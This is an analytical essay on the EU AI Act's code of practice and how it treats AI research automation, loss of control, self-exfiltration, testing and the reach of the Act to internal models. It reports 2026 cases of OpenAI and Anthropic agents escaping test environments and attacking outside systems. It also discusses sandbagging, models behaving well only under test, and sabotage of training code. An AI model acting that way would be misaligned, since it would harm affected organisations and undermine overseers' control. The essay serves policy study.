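In the first draft, the chairs listed six risks and then asked readers what should make a risk systemic. They published their own criteria with the second draft and said they had used them to identify the main risks. Some of the criteria restate the Act's definition. Four others concern whether the harm can happen quickly, whether it can set off further harms, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether a few actors or events can cause a lot of it. The remaining three are practical. Major international documents should recognise the risk, developers should be able to assess it, and someone should already have shown that at least part of it can be assessed.

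Research automation fits the criteria for speed and chain reactions well. Recursive self-improvement is close to a textbook case of both, provided the returns to research are high enough to sustain it. Research automation also fits the criterion for the number of actors well, because only a few companies can run frontier research.

It is less clear whether the acceleration is irreversible. A company can switch off its research agents, and its progress will presumably slow down. But it can't undo the discovery of a more efficient training method, which competitors may have copied by then. If the acceleration has already produced a model that nobody can control, switching off the agents that built it may not help.

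The international documents the chairs had in mind included the Hiroshima Process code of conduct and the interim international scientific report on AI safety. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which draws on international approaches, covers only part of AI research automation, so the case on this criterion is reasonable but incomplete.

In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, Brundage and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued that developers can measure autonomous AI research before they deploy a model. They added that the risks they wanted to keep, including autonomous AI research, all featured, directly or indirectly, in companies' existing voluntary commitments. A test of a model's research skills does not measure how much faster a company is moving, but the company is better placed than anyone else to find out. Loss of control, which kept its entry, is probably harder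 to assess, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

On these criteria, research automation has about as strong a claim as loss of control. Its claim is weakest under the Act's own definition, because faster research is not in itself a harm. The entry in the first draft did not solve this problem, since it named only speed and unpredictability. The chairs could have solved it by describing the harm, for instance as dangerous models arriving before governments or other companies can defend against them.

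The chairs removed the practical criteria from the third draft, saying that they might change and might depend on a signatory's circumstances. The final code keeps the four criteria about the nature of the harm and adds two more, on whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities and with its reach.

### The dispute over the list

Much of the published criticism was about the balance of the whole list. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, complained that the chairs had put speculative dangers ahead of harms already happening. It called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised" and noted that discrimination came last, despite plenty of evidence of bias in existing models. It wanted a broader entry on discrimination and new ones on privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

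The practical argument for this was that developers have limited staff and will work on the risks that the code names. The same argument can also be made for naming research automation, since a developer under commercial pressure is unlikely to assess its own speed voluntarily.

ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, called the list insufficient and proposed seven additions, including job losses, environmental damage, and AI developers becoming too big to fail. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for an explicit entry on large-scale violations of fundamental rights.

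Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, commented on the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It wrote that the item on research automation "is not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at best be a factor in other risks. It also objected that the draft's list resembled the safety frameworks of the largest developers, and that smaller ones would struggle to handle risks that lacked scientific consensus. The company has an interest here because many of its users are small developers. Its objection to the wording was still sound, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop the subject, since a factor that contributes to several serious risks may deserve its own assessment.

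Brundage and Ball also wanted a shorter list, but they would have kept research automation on it. They proposed removing risks that a developer can observe only after a model has been in use for a long time, such as effects on "society as a whole". That would have left five risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, autonomous AI research, and persuasion and manipulation.

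Brundage and Ball also noticed how much the entry on research automation covered. In 2024 developers were already using models to write code and to generate and filter training data. These uses fell within the chairs' description, though none was close to fully autonomous research. Brundage and Ball suggested keeping the description roughly as it was but judging each new model by how much it adds to what existing models can do, so that developers would not have to treat ordinary coding assistance as an emergency. However, they also expected progress towards full automation to be gradual. If each model adds only a little, every model may pass such a test even though the total change is very large.

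Not all companies were concerned about the list of risks. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticizes the draft for being too prescriptive and going beyond the Act. It objects to reporting every six months, detailed security rules and the access outside evaluators would get, but not to the choice of risks.

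By the spring of 2025 the main dispute was over discrimination, which the chairs moved from the compulsory risks to the optional ones in the third draft. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, an article in Tech Policy Press, objected to the change and cited a public letter from the AI Act's lead negotiators in support. The chairs answered that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other parts of the Act, or laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. That argument would not work for research automation, because none of the laws they named regulates how quickly a company develops AI.

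### Why research automation lost its entry

The chairs published no reason for this change. The closest they came was a note in the second draft, the one in which research automation lost its entry. They wrote that they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves", although developers should consider them when analysing risks. The note is similar to Hugging Face's objection, but it doesn't mention research automation or attribute the change to any comment.

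The principle in the note does not settle the matter either, because hacking is also a capability. Samwald and colleagues list it both as a source of risk and, under the name cyber offence, as one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The difference may be that the cyber offence entry describes a harm, large-scale attacks, and the entry on research automation did not, but the chairs never said so.

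The drafters gave no specific reason for dropping the reference to speed. In their notes to the third draft, they explained the return to the name "Loss of control" and wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, expanded the descriptions and left some risks to other laws. They mentioned neither speed nor research automation in these notes. The final code's appendix on systemic risks has no notes on changes.

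## What does the final EU code require of developers?

Article 55 of the AI Act places four duties on developers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, they must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure digitally and physically. These duties are very general, so a company could plausibly interpret "assess and mitigate" as requiring a week of testing or a year.

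The safety chapter of the code of practice sets out the details in ten commitments. Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET therefore slightly overstates the reward for signing when it calls it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company obeys the Act if it follows the code. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, still expect most developers to use the code, because regulators may look harder at anyone who takes another route.

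Suppose a company has signed the chapter and is about to release a model that can do most of a research engineer's work. The model writes training code, runs experiments and summarises the results, while people mainly decide what to investigate. Customers will use it to build software, and the company's engineers already use it to prepare its successor. The company will sell the model in Europe and has notified the Commission that it belongs in the upper tier.

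### The framework and its tiers

The company must adopt a safety and security framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The most important part of the framework is a set of risk tiers, which the company defines for each of the four specified risks based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the current model has not reached. The company must also outline in advance the safeguards each tier would require.

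Under the code, the automation of AI research is a possible cause of loss of control, so each company has to decide how much research ability would make losing control of a model a serious danger. Two companies could set very different thresholds, as in this invented example.

| Tier for loss of control | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a day of engineering work unaided | Runs a month-long research project unaided |
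| 2 | Does most of a research engineer's work | Does the work of the entire research staff |
| 3 | Does the work of the entire research staff | Builds a stronger successor with no human help |

At company A, the new model reaches the second tier, so the company has to apply whatever safeguards it promised for that tier. At company B, the model reaches no tier if it still needs help with a month-long project. Both sets of tiers appear to meet the formal requirements. Company B could also leave AI research out of its tiers and base them on how well a model evades monitoring, although some developers already include AI research in their voluntary safety policies.

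The company has to reassess its framework every 12 months after the release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One reason the code gives as an example is a material change in how the company develops models, if that change could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. Handing most research to AI agents is surely a material change, but whether it triggers an early reassessment depends on what effects the company itself expects it to have.

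### Scenarios and tests

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, the model might prepare training data that makes its successor harder to shut down. In another, engineers who receive more code than they can read might approve a faulty monitoring system. The EU code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and the company decides what is appropriate.

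The company then traces the steps by which each scenario could unfold and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, calls this a major advance because companies had mostly just compared test scores with capability thresholds. The advance is probably smaller for loss of control than for other risks. There are few past cases for calculating a probability, and the code accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate, which can hide a lot of guesswork.

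The tests have to bring out everything the model can do. Testers should give it tools equivalent to those it will have in use. If the company's research agents can launch experiments on a computing cluster, for example, a written exam about machine learning would be a poor test. Testers should also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They need enough staff and compute, and where appropriate they should be able to examine the model's internal workings and a version with few or no safeguards.

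The code gives at least 20 business days as adequate time for most risks and testing methods, but only as an example, so a company with a good enough reason could take less. Four weeks is generous for a set of exam questions, but less so for testing a model whose main skill is long projects. A single attempt at a month-long project could use up the whole period, unless the model works much faster than a person. If research automation ever shortened the gap between models to a month, the tests on one model would finish at about the time the next was ready.

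### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Independent evaluators, who have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company, also have to test the model. The code has two exceptions.

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for harm to happen. A model that has just become able to do most of an engineer's work should not qualify, but a slightly better version released two months later might.

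This exception does not appear to let a company avoid outside testing through a long series of small improvements. The earlier model must have completed the full risk assessment, unless it was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025. On the most natural reading, a model that skipped outside evaluation has not completed that assessment, so the company would have to keep comparing new versions with the last model that did.

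The other exception applies when a company cannot find anyone qualified. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A search could easily fail for research automation, because the people who know most about frontier AI research tend to work for the companies that do it, and a company is unlikely to let a rival's staff examine its unreleased model.

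The AI Office has started to define which external evaluators count as qualified. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes the feedback as positive, with some concerns, and notes that the Office's views may still change.

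After the release, the company has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow certain rules on security and disclosure.

### The decision to proceed

The company next compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed something, or the safeguards may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict or withhold the model.

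This decision covers the model's development and use as well as its sale, and the code's glossary defines "use" to include the developer's own. If company A concluded that its engineers were losing control of their research agents, it would have to fix the problem before it could continue using them, even if no customer was in danger. This is probably the code's strongest rule for anyone worried about self-improvement, but it depends on the company reaching that conclusion about its own model.

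### The model as an insider threat

The code treats AI models as a possible security threat, alongside the hackers, spies and disgruntled employees from whom companies usually protect their secrets. Its definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models that have access to sensitive resources, and signatories must guard against a model stealing its own weights or sabotaging training.

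The code's measures against insiders include background checks and training for staff, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) and checks for tampering in the training data. A model that works as a research engineer is a difficult case for these measures because it needs much of the access that an intruder would want. A sandbox strict enough to be safe may prevent the model from doing its job. Sandboxes can also fail. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the OpenAI agents that reached the internet in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw in the company's internal software.

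The code's protection against sabotage looks weak. The insider section lists only one measure against it, checking the training data, but a model doing an engineer's work could do as much damage with a subtle bug in the training code or a misreported experiment. A careful company would check those too. Signatories may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aim, but the code doesn't give them much guidance on supervising models that do this kind of work.

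### What the company reports about AI that builds AI

The company must also send the AI Office a report on the model by the day the model is released. Two items in this report relate more directly to self-improvement than any other reporting duty in the code.

Measure 7.1 requires the company to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models. The company in the example would have to disclose that the model is helping to prepare its successor. If the model also grades the successor's safety tests, the company would have to disclose that too. This disclosure is useful because a model might overlook faults that it shares with its successor.

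Under Measure 7.3, the company gives a high-level description of the techniques and resources, including other AI models and systems, that it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ in their capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans for them.

Neither measure requires companies to give figures. A company could report that its engineers use the model widely in research without disclosing whether AI does a tenth of the work or nine tenths, or how much faster the research has become. The AI Office would have to ask for those details. It might also learn something from reports under Measure 7.5, which covers developments that materially change the risks, such as a much more efficient model design or model reasoning that is harder for people to read. If research agents found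 a far cheaper way to train models, the company might have to report the discovery even if it had disclosed little about the agents.

The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company provides an interim report with its reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes under Measure 7.5. The interim report does not have to include the information in Measures 7.1 and 7.3, so the Office may not learn how the company uses AI to build AI until three weeks after the release.

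The public may learn even less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises the code for this.

The company must update its report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include a material change in how people use the model. Using the model as a lead researcher rather than an assistant could therefore require an update even if nobody had altered it. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the new version.

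For its most capable models on the market, the company must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

A six-month plan and a six-month update fit together well when research moves at a steady pace, but they would work badly during an intelligence explosion. In the scenario by Chan and colleagues, one reporting period could eventually contain about five years of progress at today's pace.

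### Reporting an escape

The code requires a developer to report to the AI Office within five days if its model copies its own weights out of secure storage without permission, which the code calls self-exfiltration. The same deadline applies to other serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights by people. It runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

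The first report covers the basic facts, such as what happened, who was harmed and how the company has responded. An analysis of the root cause can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company reports at least every four weeks, and it submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

The glossary's definition of self-exfiltration includes mere "access" to the weights by the model itself, so it literally covers a research agent that has permission to load its own weights for an experiment. The company presumably need not report this, because the reporting deadline applies only to a serious breach. It also does not have to file an incident report if the model tries to escape and the sandbox holds. The code calls this a near miss, and it may lead the company to revise its framework or the model's report.

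Companies and regulators have already had to decide what counts as a serious incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers had alleged that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May 2026 and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

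OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly, and notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The uncertain cases matter a lot for research automation, since small failures inside a company may be the best early warning of a larger one.

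### Do companies mark their own work?

The company in the example wrote its own tiers, chose its own scenarios and decided that the risk was acceptable. AI Frontiers counts this discretion among the code's gaps and contrasts it with aviation, where the US regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents at less than one per billion flight hours. CSET adds that commercial interests can easily get in the way of caution.

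The chairs did not answer this objection directly in the statement they issued with the final code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that the work had involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They urged the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and proposed a special unit to do this.

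CSET offers a more specific defence, arguing that companies cannot quietly become more tolerant when a profitable model is ready for release, because they must define their tiers in advance. This is an improvement on deciding case by case, but CSET overstates it. A company may update its framework at any time, as long as it records the changes and the reasons for them and sends the new version to the AI Office. Company A could therefore raise its second tier a few days before the release. Explaining the change to the regulator might be embarrassing, but the code doesn't require the company to wait for approval.

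The AI Office can also dispute the tiers themselves. They must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and the company must justify them. The Office sees every signatory's unredacted framework, so company B's tiers would look odd next to company A's. Companies still assess themselves, but the Office can check their assessments if it has the staff and the will to do so.

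A regulator would struggle to set the tiers for research automation because nobody knows how much AI research a company can safely automate. Aviation, by contrast, has a long record of flights and crashes from which to calculate an acceptable crash rate. AI Frontiers concedes that regulators would find it hard to set standard thresholds for every risk at this stage. Letting companies propose the tiers is reasonable for now, provided the AI Office challenges weak ones.

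### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller companies, and the safety chapter may not apply to them. Developers can still sign, since the Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, considers the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Meta refused to sign at all. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from the Commission's list.

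A company that does not sign the code must still fulfil the four duties in Article 55, but it has not promised to define tiers or describe how it uses AI to build AI. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

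### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

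The Commission imposes these fines for breaking the Act, so a signatory that departs from the code is not automatically liable. AI Frontiers doubts that the fines will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Losing access to the European market would probably worry them more, although the Commission might hesitate to withdraw a model that many European businesses depend on.

According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the European Commission prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

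It first used those powers within a month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests were made on 24 August 2026 and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

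In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not say which companies were asked. The question about theft reflects the code's idea that a model can be an insider threat, but none of the topics she described concerns how much AI research a company has automated.

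According to Euractiv, a developer that ignores a first request can receive a second, and risks a fine if it still does not answer. In October the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations. KultureGeek reported that the Commission had received both companies' replies on 24 November and had not yet penalised either.

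Checking these answers takes skilled staff. When the code came out, the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Office as a whole gained 38 people before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

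Employees are another possible source of information, and perhaps the best one on research automation, since they can see how much of the work AI does. Soder and Prović note that the final code only refers to the EU's existing whistleblower directive, which probably does not protect staff in the United States. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for reports from people who work in technology, but EU law may still not protect an engineer in California who uses it from being fired.

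## Does the EU AI Act cover a model used only inside the company that made it?

A company's duties under Article 55 apply only to models that the AI Act covers. If the Act covered a model only once it was on sale, the AI Office would supervise the products of automated research but have little say over the research itself, because companies tend to use their most capable models for that work, whether or not they have released them. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, a figure Pistillo cites. A model can do a lot of work on its successor in two months, and a company may never release some models.

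The EU AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers a model used only inside the company that made it, whereas California's law on frontier AI expressly refers to internal use. In a legal commentary revised in May 2026, Pistillo calls the question open but argues that the Act covers most internal deployment. The argument depends on several definitions, and one of its steps is weak.

### Systems and models

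The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A system combines one or more models with an interface, tools and access to computers. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a system built around the company's Gemini models. Pistillo quotes Google as saying that AlphaEvolve made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve uses.

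Article 2(1) sets out when the Act applies. A provider is a company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority.

| Who comes under the Act | For AI systems | For general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Providers placing them on the Union market | Yes | Yes |
| (a) Providers putting them into service in the Union | Yes | Not mentioned |
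| (b) Deployers located in the Union | Yes | Not mentioned |
| (c) Providers and deployers abroad, if someone uses the output in the Union | Yes | Not mentioned |

"Putting into service" fits internal deployment best, because Article 3(11) defines it to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making available, so a company that gives its European staff an in-house research agent has put that agent into service. The company could also be a deployer, since its staff use the system in the Union. The output clause has the broadest reach, and in Pistillo's example it covers a foreign company that builds and runs a research system outside the EU, then shares the results with its European staff, who use them.

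These arguments cover AI systems reasonably well, but they aren't enough for self-improvement, because the duty to assess systemic risks falls on providers of *models*. The Act's heavier rules for systems apply only to risky uses, and helping AI researchers write code is not obviously one of them. Pistillo therefore also has to show that a company can place a model on the market without anyone outside the company using it.

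### How a model could reach the market internally

One way the Act could cover such a model is through a broad reading of "placing on the market". Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), this means first supplying a model to the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for distribution or use, and even if the supply is free. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A 2023 regulation on deforestation uses the same phrase and includes in it a trader's use of goods in its own business. On this reading, a company that gives its own engineers a model for their work has placed it on the market.

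Pistillo doubts that this is the natural meaning of the words. That reading would leave very little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, and lawmakers presumably had a reason for using both phrases.

Pistillo prefers an argument from recital 97, which has four steps:

1. The company builds its model into a system that can do research, with access to code, chips and experimental results.
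2. It puts that system into service by letting its own staff use it.
3. Under recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, including Article 55 if the model is in the upper tier.

This argument does not apply to a model outside any system, but such a model could not do much research. Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the strongest ones. This is a fair point about policy, but it is less persuasive as evidence of what lawmakers intended because, as Pistillo acknowledges in a footnote, the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be seen as a lighter version of its rules for systems.

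### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page). A model that does only AI research might seem to qualify.

Pistillo considers the research exemption narrow. A model has more than one purpose if the company also plans to sell it, or lets its lawyers use it to draft contracts. According to Mishcon de Reya's page on recital 25, an AI system outside the exemption remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research. The recital also treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and work on the next commercial model looks product-oriented.

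The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product and can go up to full-scale production. Pistillo therefore classifies research by its scale and purpose. Training a small model to deceive people in order to study deception would be scientific, while finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

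Pistillo recognises that both tests have problems. Scientific research can be done on a very large scale. One of the papers announcing the Higgs boson came from a collaboration of about 3,000 people, and their work with a particle collider was not product development. The purpose of research can also change, for example if an AI system discovers a new way for models to learn and the company later uses that method in its products.

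Pistillo relies more on REACH than on the EU's data protection regulation, which interprets scientific research broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that preferred this broader reading could exempt a great deal of AI research automation, as long as the model had no other purpose. Pistillo also leaves open whether the exemption applies when a company puts a general-purpose model inside a system that it built only for research, because Article 2(6) refers to AI systems "or" AI models. If the system's purpose were enough, a company might gain the exemption by giving its researchers a separate agent from everyone else's.

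Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development "regarding" AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the full text in the legal database ETO AGORA. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) is about work people do on a model, whereas Article 2(6) is about work the model does.

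If a company uses model A to help train model B, its work on B is exempt until it releases B or starts using it. A is already in use, so on Pistillo's reading Article 2(8) no longer exempts it. The training run could therefore be regulated as a use of A, even though it is exempt as development of B.

It can be difficult to say when development ends. Anthropic has written that it deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use throughout the late stages of training. A model used this way is in service while still in development. Pistillo also does not settle whether Article 2(8) covers all of a model's training or only some of it.

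On Pistillo's reading, the three provisions are consistent. The Act does not apply while a company is developing a model, applies once the company uses the model in a system, and exempts AI used only for science. This reading has the advantage of giving each provision a separate purpose.

### Where the argument is weakest

Step three is the weak step because recital 97 has another sentence on internal use, besides the one about integrated models. Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not test the argument against it.

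The Commission's guidelines include a similar condition. The law firm Freshfields lists the guidelines' nine examples of how a company can place a general-purpose model on the market. Eight involve giving outsiders the model or access to it, for instance through an app or a cloud service. The ninth is use in internal processes, but only if these processes are essential to what the company provides to outsiders or affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission repeats the condition in its FAQ. Pistillo cites the ninth example to support the broad reading but leaves out the condition, which makes the guidelines look more favourable to that reading than they are.

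Much therefore depends on whether automating AI research is "essential" for providing a product. An AI company's main product is its next model, and an internal model that writes the training code and much of the training data for that product is clearly part of producing it. The company could reply that its engineers would have managed without the internal model, only more slowly. That reply becomes less believable as AI does more of the work, so the Act would be easier to apply to a company that automates nearly all its research than to one that uses AI as an assistant.

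The company could also reply that research into a future product does not yet provide anything to anyone. This is harder to answer, because while the model is doing the research, nobody knows whether its successor will work or whether the company will sell it. The model's legal status might become clear only after the research is finished.

The reference to people's rights could also bring an internal model under the Act. A research model that processes European users' conversations to choose training data might affect their rights, but one that tests ways to train models faster probably would not.

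A company could also object to step three on the more basic ground that a recital cannot override the Act's articles. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Pistillo relies on the same principle about recitals elsewhere, to reject a reading of recital 109 that would have widened the scientific exemption.

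### Models that the company later sells

A company's obligations before release are clearer for a model that it will later sell than for one it only uses internally. Pistillo points out that the code of practice calls for assessing and reducing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model reaches the market.

Non-signatories also have some duties before release. LexisNexis reported in April 2025 that a Commission question-and-answer paper recognised duties connected with the development stage, including notifying the Commission about a model expected to pass the compute threshold, documenting its training and testing, and mitigating the sources of systemic risk.

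These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act. The most plausible explanation is that a company that wants to sell a model in the EU must be able to show that it managed the risks while developing it. If so, the AI Office would mostly check this afterwards. Measures 7.1 and 7.3 of the code require descriptions of a model's role in developing other models, but these aren't due until the day of release, when the model may already have done months of research.

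The rules for the whole lifecycle are also written on the assumption that a model will be released. They let the AI Office examine a commercial model's early development, but a company that uses its best model only internally could argue that it has no obligations under them.

### Three cases

The table compares Pistillo's reading with a narrow reading, under which the Act covers a general-purpose model only after the company makes it available to outsiders.

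| Model | Pistillo's reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model that staff use in a European office | Covered | Not covered until release |
| A model used only in the United States to train a successor, which the company sells in Europe | Uncertain, though the successor is covered | Only the successor is covered |
| A model that the company never releases | Covered if staff in the Union use it | Never covered |

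Pistillo's argument is strongest for the European office, because the staff use the system in the Union and the company supplied it for that purpose. The sentence on purely internal processes is still an obstacle if they use the model for something inessential. Even if Pistillo is right, the company could avoid the Act by blocking access from Europe, which would disrupt its work very little if most of its researchers worked elsewhere. A rule that companies could avoid this way would give them a reason to keep their most advanced research out of the EU.

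In the second case, A is again the model in the United States and B is its successor. "Own use in the Union" does not cover A, because nobody uses A there. The output clause seems more likely to apply, since recital 12 gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of output, and training data written by A is content. But the company uses that data in the United States, and only B reaches Europe. Calling B the "output" of A because A helped to train it would stretch the word a long way. Pistillo's own example, research results sent to European staff, is much easier to defend.

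The Commission's guidelines may cover A more readily than Article 2(1)(c) does. If A was essential for building B, and the company sells B to Europeans, then A was used in an internal process essential for providing a product. A strict reader would object that selling B in Europe does not place A on the European market, and that guidelines cannot extend the law. The AI Office could still ask about A when it examined B, since a fault or sabotage in B's training is a risk of B, but A would have finished its part in the work by then.

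The never-released model is the most troubling of the three. It could be the strongest model in the world, and the company could use it to build successors that it also never releases. On the narrow reading, the Act would not cover any of them. On Pistillo's reading, coverage would depend mainly on whether someone in the Union used the system or its output, which has very little to do with how dangerous the model is. A company that trained such a model solely for research could also try to claim the scientific exemption.

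### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Because the agents were being tested, the Commission had to consider how far the exemption in Article 2(8) goes.

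The Commission's first answer was close to Pistillo's reading. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that using a model internally, including for this kind of testing, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He wanted the Commission to clarify the exemption quickly, and said the Act would need updating if it turned out to be too broad.

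By October the emphasis had changed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

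Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Scannell argued that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

Scannell's reading fits the wording better. A company places a system on the market or puts it into service by supplying it, and an escape is not a supply. Effects on the market are not among the triggers in Article 2(1). The output clause comes closest to covering an escape, but the victims of a hack do not "use" the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

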